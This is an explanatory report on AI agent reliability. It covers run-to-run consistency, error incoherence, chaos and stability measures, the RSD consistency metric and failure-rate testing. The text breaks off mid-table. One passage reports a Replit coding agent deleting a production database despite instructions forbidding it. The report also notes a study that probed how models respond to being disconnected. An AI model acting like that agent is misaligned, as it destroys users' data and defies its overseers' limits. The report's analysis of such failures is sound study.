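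The strongest recent models still get inconsistent results on tasks at the edge of their ability. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) has agents work out how an electronic circuit behaves by experimenting on its pins, then rebuild it. Each model attempted 18 tasks twice. GPT-6 Astra passed both trials on five tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 on six. Each model's scores in the two trials differed by about 16 points on average.

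When the agents also received guidance about the circuit's function, these gaps shrank to 11 points for GPT-6 Astra and 7 for Claude Opus 5.5, but widened for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro. This could happen if the guidance moved weaker agents from steady failure to occasional success. GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max had small gaps only because they scored close to zero both times.

### Fifteen models over two years

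Rabanser and colleagues compared 15 models released over 24 months. Accuracy rose steadily, while overall reliability, the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores, improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on tau-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, a difference they tentatively attribute to GAIA's more open-ended tasks.

The final version of the study added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. According to Princeton University's tracker, all four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but their reliability rose much more slowly. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Princeton gives GPT-5.5 an overall reliability of 0.89 on tau-bench and 0.79 on GAIA. The tracker has no results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so it can't show whether the trend continued in late 2026.

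GPT-5.5 solved far more of the tau-bench tasks than GPT-5.2, but the chance that two runs of the same task ended differently fell only from about 16% to 13%, after correcting for the small number of runs.

The tracker's scores for outcome consistency show the pattern that 2p(1 − p) predicts:

| Agent's accuracy | Number of agents | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 1 | 0.80 |
| 28–71% | 10 | 0.55–0.73 |
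| 75–80% | 4 | 0.81–0.87 |

The least accurate agent was about as consistent as the four most accurate, and the agents in between were less consistent. A model whose accuracy improves from 17% to 50% can therefore become less consistent on the same benchmark, then regain consistency as its accuracy approaches 80%.

Results across GAIA's three difficulty levels also fit this explanation. As difficulty increased, consistency typically rose or fell steadily, depending on the model, although Rabanser and colleagues had thought that results might vary most on the medium questions. Harder questions move a strong model's success rate from near 100% towards 50%, which lowers consistency, and a weak model's from 50% towards zero, which raises it.

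How far reliability "lags" accuracy depends partly on the scales used to measure them. The two rise together across the tracker's 15 agents, with a correlation of 0.92. But the least accurate agent scores only 17% on accuracy and already 0.69 on reliability, so its reliability score has much less room to improve.

The most accurate agent's reliability is 0.85, which is 0.16 points higher than the other agent's. About four fifths of that difference comes from the Brier score, which largely follows accuracy. Consistency and robustness together account for only about 0.03 points. The evidence for slow progress is therefore stronger for consistency and robustness than for the overall score.

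### Larger models and reasoning models

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a problem in more ways. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and a small model may be consistent because it fails the same tasks every time.

The order of an agent's actions should help separate the two explanations, because an agent that always fails can still act in a different order from run to run. The tracker shows no simple pattern between variation in order and accuracy. Of the 15 agents, the two whose order varied most were the least accurate and the most accurate.

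Other properties do tend to improve with size. Larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and less likely to break rules.

Reasoning models were also more reliable than other models on average, though their accuracy improved more than their reliability did. They showed no significant advantage in consistency on tau-bench or in predictability on GAIA. Most of the reasoning models are also newer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

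### Could capability make reliability tests redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a perfectly accurate agent would need no separate test of consistency. They compare this to saying that a classifier that never makes a mistake treats every group equally, which is true but tells us little about real classifiers.

High accuracy limits inconsistency well before it reaches 100%. At 80% accuracy, two runs of the same task can have different outcomes at most 32% of the time. That limit falls to 9.5% at 95% accuracy and 2% at 99%. On a fixed set of tasks, measuring outcome consistency separately therefore becomes less useful as agents become more accurate.

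Accuracy sets no such limit on sensitivity. An agent could solve every task in a benchmark, then fail half of them when the wording changes. Developers could account for this sensitivity by measuring accuracy across all the wordings, data formats and tool faults the agent will encounter, but the accuracy test would then include a robustness test.

### How much of a model's error is random?

When a model fails, it may make the same mistake every time or a different one in each run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, measure the balance between the two. They split a model's average error into two parts:

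error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance measures how widely its individual answers scatter around that average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

incoherence = variance / error

In their software experiments, each unit test counts as 1 if the agent's code passes and 0 if it fails. If the code passes a test with probability p, the bias is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p). They add up as follows:

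| Chance of passing | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

For a single test, incoherence equals the chance of passing. For several tests, it is the sum of the variances divided by the total error. Agent A, which always solves the same eight of ten tasks, has an incoherence of 0, while agent B, which solves every task with probability 0.8, has an incoherence of 0.8.

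Critics objected to the measure because, as the table shows, incoherence can rise even as an agent becomes more accurate and more consistent. When the chance of passing rises from 50% to 90%, the agent makes a fifth as many errors and the chance that two runs end differently falls from 50% to 18%, but incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

An incoherence near 1 means that a model is right on average but makes occasional slips. A model that picks one of four answers at random has an incoherence of only 0.5 on the squared-error version of the measure. In a blog post about the study, Hägele and colleagues describe an incoherence of 1 as random error, which is therefore easy to misread.

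The study measures incoherence only by how much final results vary. An agent that wrongly refuses every refund therefore has an incoherence of 0, however muddled its reasoning is. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of incoherence, which usually describes behaviour whose parts work against each other, such as booking a flight and then cancelling it for no reason.

Hägele and colleagues used the term "incoherence" in the original abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* and changed it to "error-incoherence" in the revised paper. In their revised blog post, they explain that they care mainly about the kinds of errors a model makes, rather than the number.

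### Longer reasoning and more varied errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, all from 2025. The tasks included:

- multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU)
- the 500 software repairs in SWE-Bench-Verified
- questions related to AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected

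Each task had at least 30 answers or runs. For GPQA and MMLU, the prompt used ten different sets of example questions, with three answers collected for each set. The variance on those benchmarks therefore includes some sensitivity to the prompt as well as variation between identical runs.

On every benchmark measured, models were more incoherent on tasks where their reasoning was longer on average or they took more actions. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of every size had nearly the same incoherence at a given reasoning length, even though the larger ones were more accurate.

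Models also reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To control for this, Hägele and colleagues divided each question's answers into a longer and a shorter half. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but incoherence was substantially higher in the longer one. They found the same in software repair when they divided runs by the number of actions.

This comparison rules out differences in difficulty between questions as the explanation, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes varied errors. For some questions, a short argument may support only one answer, while a long one can support several. A model may also reason longer in runs where it is already confused.

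Deliberately changing the length of a model's reasoning is a better test of whether long reasoning causes incoherence. When Hägele and colleagues gave the models larger reasoning budgets, accuracy improved, and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning is therefore more likely to be a sign of incoherence than its cause. A developer could have someone check the longest runs first.

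Averaging several answers reduced variance much more. Averaging E answers cuts variance to 1/E of its original size and leaves bias unchanged, which Hägele and colleagues confirmed with o4-mini for groups of up to 32 answers. If variance makes up half of the error, averaging eight answers removes 44% of the total error and lowers incoherence from 50% to 11%. An agent can average the results of repeated calculations, but not actions it has already taken, such as sending payments.

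### Larger models and the remaining errors

The effect of model size on incoherence depended on question difficulty. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on the easiest MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, the larger models were more accurate, but their incoherence stayed about the same or rose because their bias fell faster than their variance. This trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not.

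Two other results seem to show incoherence rising with capability, but neither comes from repeated runs of the same task. In one, Hägele and colleagues trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The models ran at temperature 0 from 4,096 starting points, so the variance came from differences between starting points.

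The other result comes from a survey about 60 entities (people, animals, organizations and AI models). Five people ranked them by intelligence, and six others ranked them by how coherently they behaved. The more intelligent the first group considered an entity, the less coherent the second group tended to find it. This is evidence only about people's impressions, and it comes from just 11 people.

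The paper's abstract emphasizes the settings in which larger models were more incoherent. Critics pointed out that many of the comparisons showed no change in incoherence or a decrease. The revised blog post uses more cautious wording, describing the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as "inconsistent" and calling the finding about long tasks the most robust.

Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their experiments support this prediction only weakly, because they used 2025 models and mostly tasks with a known right answer. The researchers also warn that bias could dominate if developers train a capable model towards a badly chosen goal.

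A single measure of variance also combines failures that need different remedies. An agent may lose track of an instruction, never look up a fact it needs, or copy its own earlier errors. Reminding it of the instruction would help only with the first. Researchers could try each remedy on the same set of failed runs and count how many then succeed. Developers would learn more from those counts than from the total variance.

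### Does a better model cope better with changes?

Very large differences in capability do seem to affect stability, since Bogavelli and colleagues found GPT-5.2 much steadier under small prompt edits than the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Among stronger models, accuracy is a poor guide to stability. In the Princeton tracker, prompt robustness correlates with accuracy at only about 0.1. The seven agents with accuracy above 60% range in prompt robustness from 0.80 to 0.95, so some lost about 5% of their successes when prompts were reworded, and others lost about 20%. Rabanser and colleagues do see modest improvements in the latest models.

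A model can score high on clean tasks and still be unusually fragile, as DeepSeek-V4-Flash was on Xu and colleagues' office tasks. A company choosing between two capable models therefore has to test both on altered versions of its own tasks.

Clearer instructions may make an agent's behavior more stable than switching models would. Yagubyan found that the arguments in agents' tool calls were 28% less consistent on ambiguous tasks than on clearly structured ones. The choice of model explained only 8% of the variation in arguments, which was not statistically significant. The model had a clearer effect on which tools agents used and in what order. Variation in arguments was not significantly linked to correctness in this study, so clearer instructions might make an agent steadier without making it right more often.

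## Can stability be defined mathematically, and are agents chaotic?

In mathematics, stability concerns what happens to a small difference as a system runs. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a nudge, while a marble balanced on an upturned bowl rolls away. Engineers can often prove whether an aircraft or a power grid is stable. Nobody has proved whether an AI agent that chooses its own actions is stable, and the evidence that agents are chaotic is limited.

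The definitions all start from a dynamical system, which is a set of possible states and a rule that produces the next state from the present one:

sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, ξₜ)

Here s is the state, F is one step of the agent and its environment, and ξ is anything that varies from outside, such as random sampling or rounding. The state has to include the environment as well as the agent's context, because two runs with identical text can end differently if another customer has bought the last seat on a flight in one of them.

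Farid (2026) reviews about 200 papers in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* and distinguishes three dynamical systems in a language model. The first advances layer by layer as the model computes a single token, the second with each training update, and the third with each token the model generates. A claim that "language models are chaotic" could be about any of them, but an agent's run depends mainly on the third.

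### How fast do two runs separate?

Suppose two copies of a system start a distance d₀ apart and are a distance d_K apart after K steps. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which they separate:

λ = (1/K) ln(d_K / d₀)

If the gap starts at 0.001 and doubles at every step, it reaches 0.001 × 2¹⁰, or about 1, after ten steps. The exponent is (1/10) ln(1,024), which equals ln 2, or about 0.69. If the gap halved at every step, the exponent would be −0.69.

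A positive exponent limits how far ahead anyone can predict. In this example, a gap of one millionth would take 20 steps to reach 1, and measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely would add only ten steps. Weather forecasts have a limited range for the same reason.

A chaotic system has a positive exponent, stays within bounds, and never settles into a repeating pattern, even though its rule contains no randomness. A positive exponent alone is not enough, because two bank accounts that earn compound interest drift apart exponentially but are easy to predict.

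Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Reasoning Space*, used this kind of reasoning to estimate how long a model can reason before errors take over. They assume that existing error grows by a factor of e^λ at each step and that each step adds random noise with variance σ². If the model can tolerate a total error variance of Ψ, the longest useful chain has about

N* = (1/2λ) ln(1 + Ψ(e^(2λ) − 1)/σ²)

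steps. With errors that double at each step, noise of 0.001 and a tolerance of 1, the limit is about 11 steps. Making the noise ten times smaller raises it only to 14, while halving λ raises it to 20. If the formula is right, developers gain more by slowing the growth of errors than by making each step slightly more accurate.

But the formula assumes that similar states always lead to similar next states, and a single changed token can make this false. The researchers' system, Halo, estimates λ indirectly from how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier text. When the estimated error passes a threshold, the model summarizes its reasoning, and Halo restarts it with only the original question and the summary. Halo solved 76.4% of tasks on RULER, a test of long inputs, about three times the rate of one competing method. This is evidence that clearing the context can help, but the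 benefit could come simply from a shorter context.

### When do disturbances stay small?

A system is contracting if every step brings any two states closer by at least a fixed factor c, which is less than 1:

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y)

After K steps, the gap is at most cᴷ times its original size. If a disturbance also adds up to w at each step, the gap stays below

cᴷ × d₀ + w/(1 − c).

With c = 0.5 and w = 1, the long-run gap is at most 2. With c = 1 and the same w, the disturbances would add up, and the gap could reach 100 after 100 steps.

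Input-to-state stability is a more general version of this property. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in control systems, give the standard definition:

‖x(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0)‖, t) + γ(largest disturbance so far)

Here x is the system's deviation from its target. The β term depends on the starting deviation and fades to zero over time. The γ term depends only on the size of the disturbance and is zero when there is none. For example, in a heated room with a good thermostat, an open window lowers the temperature by a limited amount, and the temperature recovers once someone closes the window.

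Du and Chan describe how a language model could work inside such a system. The model sets targets and limits every few seconds or minutes, and a conventional controller with proven stability handles the fast movements. The model's mistakes then count as disturbances, so limited mistakes cause limited deviations. The survey calls this "a design template, not a theorem", because engineers still have to prove a limit on the mistakes in each application.

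Developers can sometimes impose stability by limiting what an agent can do. If the software lets a model set a thermostat only between 18 and 24 degrees, the room will stay near that range however badly the model reasons. The room may still be too cold all winter, because stability doesn't ensure that the model chooses the right temperature.

This approach doesn't extend to an agent that chooses its own tool calls. Proofs of this kind usually require errors of limited size and Lipschitz continuity, meaning the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Du and Chan note that language models come with neither property. For example, replacing "Friday" with "Monday" in a booking is a small edit with a large effect. The survey places autonomous tool-using planners in the category with the weakest guarantees, which rest on testing rather than proof. *A Control-Theoretic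 Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026), which models agents with memory and tools as controllers, also leaves complete stability guarantees to future work.

### Sudden jumps after a changed token

Without a proof, researchers have tried to measure how differences grow. In *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (March 2025), Li, Leng and colleagues concluded that language models are chaotic systems. They found that signals in Qwen2-14B grew by about 32% per layer in the first ten layers and about 8% per layer after that. But growth in a signal's size doesn't show that two nearby signals separate, since both can grow while pointing the same way. The number of layers is also fixed, so we can infer little from this about an agent's hundredth step.

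Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, followed the text as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, generated it at temperature 0. They left the prompt's words unchanged and added random noise, with a total size of 0.00025 to 0.0005, to its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the prompt inside the model. They then compared the two runs' final hidden states, the vectors from which the model computes next-token probabilities. Their main measure was cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors and is 0 when they point the same way.

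In about 90% of the pairs, both runs at first produced identical tokens, and the distance between their hidden states could shrink, which gives a negative exponent. Then the noise changed one token, and the distance soon jumped to its upper limit. The split resembles the one at token 94 in the Django repair.

A Lyapunov exponent describes such a jump poorly. If the distance stays at 0.001 and then leaps to 0.5 at token 50, the exponent up to that point is ln(500)/50, or 0.12. If the leap comes at token 500, the exponent is 0.012. If the distance starts at one millionth and leaps at token 50, the exponent is 0.26. The exponent therefore depends on when the token changed and how small the researcher made the noise, not on a steady rate of growth. Jaca and colleagues likewise found that exponential curves fitted poorly and couldn't estimate a robust overall exponent. They therefore also measured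 the number of tokens before the first difference, which they consider more robust.

They also limited how many earlier tokens the model could attend to. With a window of one token, the noise couldn't spread and the runs never diverged. With very small windows, they diverged almost at once. At intermediate sizes, they never diverged, because identical new tokens pushed the altered prompt out of the window. With large windows, the prompt stayed in the window and the runs eventually diverged. So runs diverge only if the noise stays in the window until the model has to choose between tokens with nearly equal probabilities.

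### Three regimes of numerical error

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, studied much smaller changes, in single passes through Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They also altered the prompt's embedding, but they measured the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance between final hidden states. With 32-bit arithmetic, they found three regimes:

- Constant: below roughly 10⁻¹⁰, rounding erased the change and the output was identical to the last bit.
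- Chaotic: slightly above that limit, rounding errors dominated and the output jumped unpredictably.
- Signal-dominated: for much larger changes, such as 0.1, the real change in the input outweighed the rounding.

Sensitivity, measured as how far Llama's hidden state moved divided by how far the input moved, averaged almost nine million on one set of questions. The average was this large because rare jumps in the hidden state were divided by extremely small input steps. Most steps changed nothing, so the median was zero. The hidden state never moved by more than 0.015.

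Small jumps can change the output when two tokens are nearly tied. The researchers altered the prompt "The capital of France is" until the top two tokens had almost equal scores, then tried a fine grid of changes no larger than 10⁻⁸. The winning token differed in about 16% of pairs of neighbouring points. This shows how irregular the boundary between the two tokens is. Most choices aren't this close, so the test doesn't measure how often an agent encounters such a boundary.

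Another result in the paper suggests that the chaotic regime comes from the computer's arithmetic, not the function the model has learned. A single measurement put Llama's sensitivity in one direction above 900, although the theoretical maximum was 615. Averaging 100 measurements with slightly different noise lowered the estimate to about 600. With 64-bit numbers, the chaotic behaviour appeared only at much smaller changes to the input. The paper suggests that numerical chaos explains failure rates of 23% to 31% in systems of several cooperating agents, but it tested no agents, and those failures could have many other causes.

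### Does this count as chaos?

The runs in Jaca and colleagues' experiment are sensitive to tiny changes and stay within bounds, as chaotic systems do. But the usual definition of chaos concerns differences that can be made as small as one likes, and the smallest possible edit to text replaces one character. Researchers, unlike customers, can also add noise to the embeddings, and they can make that noise as small as rounding allows.

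Cosine distance also can't exceed 2, so once two runs contain unrelated text, further steps can't move them much further apart. Averaging over a longer run then pushes the exponent towards zero, even if the runs have nothing in common.

The choice of distance also changes the result. Jaca and colleagues tried several measures, and some showed an abrupt step where others showed a gradual rise. The growth became smoother when they compared whole sentences instead of single tokens. They reasonably take the common pattern as evidence that the sensitivity is real, but an exponent fitted to one curve wouldn't match one fitted to another. None of these distances measures what a customer cares about. "23 May" and "24 May" have similar embeddings, while two differently worded confirmations of the same flight may not.

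At temperatures above 0, random sampling can also make two runs diverge from exactly the same state, even if the agent is not chaotic. The starting distance between these runs is zero, so the formula for λ would divide by zero.

Farid lists the exponent for generated text as an open problem that nobody has measured in language models. Even less is known about agents, because the studies by Jaca and by Islam and their colleagues used no tools. Tools could push runs further apart or bring them back together, for example if two different searches return the same flights. The evidence so far shows that small changes can alter a model's output when two tokens are almost equally likely, but it doesn't establish that agents are chaotic.

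### Loops that settle down

Some repeated processes converge. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) had an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model rewrite a sentence about music 50 times at a temperature of 0.8, each time starting from the previous version. One prompt was to make the sentence slightly more fluent while keeping its meaning, and another was to summarize the sentence and negate its main idea.

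The fluency loop soon settled. Successive versions had a similarity of 0.82 to 0.95, where 1 means identical in meaning, and similarity to the original levelled off at about 0.75. The negation loop kept changing the meaning, and the similarity between successive versions was mostly 0.2 to 0.6. Both loops used the same model, so the difference came from the instruction.

An attractor is a region that a system settles into. Tacheny's fluency loop appears to have one, but the experiment used only one starting sentence, so it doesn't show that different starting points would come together. Chaotic systems can also have attractors, and two runs can separate inside one. Repeating the experiment from many slightly different sentences would be a better test of contraction.

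Farid gives stronger examples. Repeated paraphrasing often ends in a cycle of two versions, even with random sampling. Language models also fall into loops in which they repeat the same phrase. If the repeated token leads its nearest rival by Δ logits at temperature T, the chance of leaving the loop at that step is roughly proportional to

e^(−Δ/T).

If the leading token is 5 logits ahead of one close rival, the chance of sampling the rival is about 1 in 150 at temperature 1 and 1 in 22,000 at temperature 0.5. In tests with GPT-2 and Pythia, two older open models, the lead grew as the loop repeated and then levelled off. Because the lead stops growing, a model would eventually escape if it could run forever, but it may reach its token limit first. Raising the temperature or deleting the repeated text removed exact loops, but neither produced more coherent text than the best fixed temperature.

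These loops show why mathematical stability isn't always desirable. An agent that keeps clicking a broken button is in a stable state, and small disturbances won't get it out of the loop.

### Comparing what actions mean

Instead of measuring distances between hidden states, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, compare what two runs do. Their metric adapts bisimulation, which reinforcement learning researchers use to decide whether two states are equivalent. Two states are equivalent if they give the same immediate reward and lead to equivalent states. The bisimulation distance turns this into a number:

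distance = difference in reward now + γ × distance between the possible next states

The discount γ, between 0 and 1, gives later differences less weight. States that are close by this measure lead to similar rewards.

A deployed agent usually receives no reward, so Recursive Semantic Divergence (RSD) replaces the difference in reward with a disagreement score. A language model judges each pair of actions. The score is 0 if each action implies the other, 1 if they contradict each other, and 0.5 otherwise. RSD is the expected discounted total for two independent runs that start from the same state:

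RSD = average of (d₀ + γd₁ + γ²d₂ + …)

Suppose γ is 0.9 and two booking runs look up the same reservation, which scores 0. They then search for flights on different dates, 23 May and 24 May, which scores 1. Their next messages to the passenger partly overlap, which scores 0.5. The total for this pair is 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 0.5, or about 1.3.

Calculating the average exactly would require every possible run, so the researchers train a small neural network on many recorded pairs. The network estimates the score from the text so far, before the run finishes.

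The equation that defines RSD is a contraction because γ is less than 1. Applying it repeatedly to any initial guess leads to the same value, which is at most 10 when γ is 0.9. This proves that the score is well defined, but not that the agent's runs converge.

A low RSD limits how often runs disagree. If a state's score is 0.1, two runs contradict each other on the next action at most 10% of the time, and the agent chooses one particular action, or an equivalent, at least 80% of the time. The second bound applies only to scores below 0.25. Both bounds assume that the judge correctly identifies equivalent actions, and they apply to the true score but may not hold for the network's estimate.

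### Does training on RSD make agents steadier?

The researchers rewarded Qwen models for low RSD and tested them on ToolSandbox and on τ²-bench, the successor to tau-bench. Each model attempted eight tasks eight times. The table shows results for the Qwen-2.5 models. "Variation" is the standard deviation of the agent's progress divided by its mean.

| Benchmark and model size | Variation before | Variation after | pass@1 before | pass@1 after |
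|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox, 3B | 0.90 | 0.44 | 14.1% | 18.8% |
| ToolSandbox, 7B | 0.38 | 0.28 | 29.7% | 25.0% |
| τ²-bench, 3B | 1.32 | 0.91 | 9.4% | 15.6% |
| τ²-bench, 7B | 0.78 | 0.89 | 11.2% | 12.5% |

Variation fell in three of these four settings, and in seven of eight when the researchers included newer Qwen-3.5 models. The success rates are much less informative, because a difference of three or four successes in 64 attempts would explain each change. The study also reports a pass^3 of 20.0% for the untrained 3B model on ToolSandbox, above its pass@1 of 14.1%. Pass^3 cannot exceed pass@1 on the same set of tasks, so the two figures evidently cover different sets.

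Dividing the standard deviation by the mean makes the results harder to interpret. On one τ²-bench task, the 7B model's average progress fell from 0.375 to 0.125 and its standard deviation fell from 0.518 to 0.354. The runs became more alike because more of them failed, yet the ratio rose from 1.4 to 2.8. The ratio can also fall just because an agent makes more progress on average.

Measured directly, disagreement between runs fell after training on one benchmark but not the other. GPT-4.1 compared the 7B model's runs, and the model's RSD on ToolSandbox dropped from 0.672 before training to 0.317 afterwards. On τ²-bench, it barely changed, from 0.873 to 0.875. All four scores are above 0.25, so the guarantee of one dominant action wouldn't apply.

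RSD has some advantages over trajectory metrics that compare finished sequences of actions. It treats two wordings of the same reply as equal, and it can be used to detect disagreement during a run or as a training reward. But it compares actions at the same position in each run, so if one agent makes an extra harmless lookup, all its later actions shift by one position and may count as disagreements. An edit distance would count only the one insertion.

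The discount can also hide an important difference late in a task. With γ at 0.9, the twentieth action counts only 14% as much as the first, but a booking agent usually changes the ticket near the end. Because RSD leaves out rewards, an agent that refuses every refund in the same way gets a perfect score of 0.

### What a company can calculate

| Measure | Can a company calculate it for its agent? | What it guarantees |
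|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov exponent of hidden states | Only with access to the model's internals | Nothing about results |
| Tokens or actions before the first difference | Yes, from logs of repeated runs | Nothing about results |
| Contraction or input-to-state stability | Not for the model; often for a conventional controller beneath it | Limited deviation from the target, which may be wrong |
| Bisimulation distance | Rarely, because it needs rewards and the probabilities of every next state | Similar rewards from similar states |
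| RSD | Approximately, from repeated runs and a judge | Limited disagreement, even if every run is wrong |

Of these, only the bisimulation distance directly relates to how well a task goes, and it is usually impossible to compute exactly. Even when it can be computed, it guarantees only that results will be similar, and they could all be poor.

Control engineers can also use safety filters, which don't require the model to be stable. Du and Chan describe how these filters check each proposed command and change or block it if it would take the system outside a permitted set of states. One such system turns a user's rules into formal logic and blocks any action that would break them. For a booking agent, a filter could block every ticket change to a date the passenger hasn't confirmed. This would be guaranteed to work whatever the model generated, provided the filter read the date correctly,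 but the agent might still never finish the booking.

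## How stable must an agent be before it is trusted with a task?

How often an agent can acceptably fail depends on how much harm a failure does, whether someone can undo it, and whether a person checks the work before it takes effect. An agent can repeat a failed flight search a second later, but if it cancels the wrong ticket, the passenger may lose the whole fare.

In 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database, the live data a business depends on, even though its instructions forbade it. Rabanser and colleagues list the agent among several that seemed capable in internal assessments but failed in real use. They don't attribute the deletion to a reworded prompt or any other small perturbation.

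One such deletion can cost more than thousands of successful runs have saved. The agent was able to ignore the instruction, but it could not have deleted the data if its account had lacked permission to do so.

### What failure rate can a company afford?

Suppose an agent saves a company $5 on every task, and each failure costs c dollars. On average, the agent saves money if its failure rate is below 5/c. The costs in this table are invented.

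| Failure | Cost | Highest affordable failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| An hour of staff time to redo the work | $50 | 10% |
| A non-refundable ticket for the wrong day | $500 | 1% |
| A deleted production database | $500,000 | 0.001% |

Now suppose a clerk checks each ticket before the agent buys it. The check costs $2 and catches nine errors in ten. The saving falls to $3 per task, but only a tenth of the errors still cost $500, so the company can tolerate a failure rate of 3/(0.1 × 500), or 6%, instead of 1%.

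These limits are averages, and a company that could not survive the loss of its database needs a much stricter limit. It also cannot hold the software liable for the loss. After Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong advice about refunds, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay damages.

Rabanser and colleagues make the same distinction between agents that assist a person and agents that act alone. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a useful assistant but unacceptable without supervision. Their plain-language account puts the accuracy required for autonomous work in high-stakes settings at 99.9% to 99.999%. No current agent comes close to this level, according to Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial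 Intelligence Agents* (2026), which the same team sent to the US government in March.

The researchers don't derive that range, and the table suggests it is too strict for some jobs and perhaps too lax for others. Their overall reliability score can't show whether the range is right either, because a score of 0.85 doesn't mean an agent succeeds 85% of the time.

### What can a clean test prove?

Suppose an agent completes n independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is only 5%:

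(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate the test supports |
|---|---|
| 30 | under 10% |
| 300 | under 1% |
| 3,000 | under 0.1% |
| 300,000 | under 0.001% |

A good agent can easily fail such a test. An agent that fails once in 500 runs on average is well within the 1% limit, but it has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 300 runs. The developer can allow for one failure by planning a longer test. The bound is then about 4.7/n, so about 475 runs are enough to support "under 1%".

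The developer has to choose the length of the test in advance. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, but a developer who runs the whole test 14 times has about a 50% chance of seeing at least one clean result. The developer also has to restart the count after fixing a fault, because the earlier runs tested a different agent.

Short tasks are cheap to repeat. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* puts the price of three runs on a question-answering task at 3 to 15 cents. At that price, 3,000 runs cost $30 to $150 and 300,000 runs cost $3,000 to $15,000. Tasks that take an agent hours cost far more to repeat, and estimates of the agent's 99% time horizon are too uncertain to use instead.

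### Why the bound covers only the tested conditions

The formula assumes that each run is an independent draw from the requests the agent will receive in use. Suppose a developer runs ten booking tasks 30 times each. If the agent always gets the same result on the same task, as it would on a deterministic server with fixed tool replies, the 300 runs contain no more information than ten runs, one per task, and the bound is 26% instead of 1%.

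Kinds of request that weren't tested cause a similar problem. If 5% of customers write in a way the test didn't cover, and the agent fails half of them, its failure rate in use is at least 2.5%, no matter how many test runs it passed.

The bound also applies only to failures that the test can detect. If the checking program misses half of them, 300 apparently clean runs support only the claim that the failure rate is under 2%. Sayash Kapoor, one of the Princeton researchers, says in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that earlier tests checked only whether the agent had booked the right flight, so they could miss a serious mistake along the way.

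### Targets in aviation and industrial safety

A manufacturer would need three billion flight hours without a catastrophe to demonstrate, by testing alone, that it meets aviation's target of one catastrophe per billion flight hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take more than 340 years to complete those hours.

Engineers therefore require flight-critical software to behave deterministically as well as pass tests. Nuclear regulators model thousands of ways a reactor could fail and estimate the probability of each. Nobody has a comparable model for AI agents. Rabanser and colleagues note that researchers haven't yet agreed on how to classify agents' failures, so the case for trusting an agent rests mostly on tests, which can't measure such small probabilities.

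Industrial control has more modest targets. For a protective function that acts only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown, the strictest of the four safety integrity levels in the standard IEC 61508 allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 10,000 demands. (Rabanser and colleagues give one in 100,000, the bottom of that level's range.) Supporting a claim that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 runs would take about 30,000 runs without a failure, which is feasible for a short task.

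The units matter in these comparisons. An agent that handles 100 requests an hour and fails once in 1,000 requests fails every ten hours. Most of these failures may be harmless, but the aviation target counts only catastrophes. For a fair comparison, a company has to count its agent's severe failures separately.

### Do runs that disagree warn of failure?

A test before release gives one failure rate for a whole class of tasks, but running a live task repeatedly can show which answers to doubt. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, four models answered each of 200 questions ten times. The study flagged a model's runs when they followed many different sequences of actions or gave widely varying answers. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages.

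| Model | Questions with an alarm | Wrong majority answers among them | Wrong majority answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 31 | 26 |
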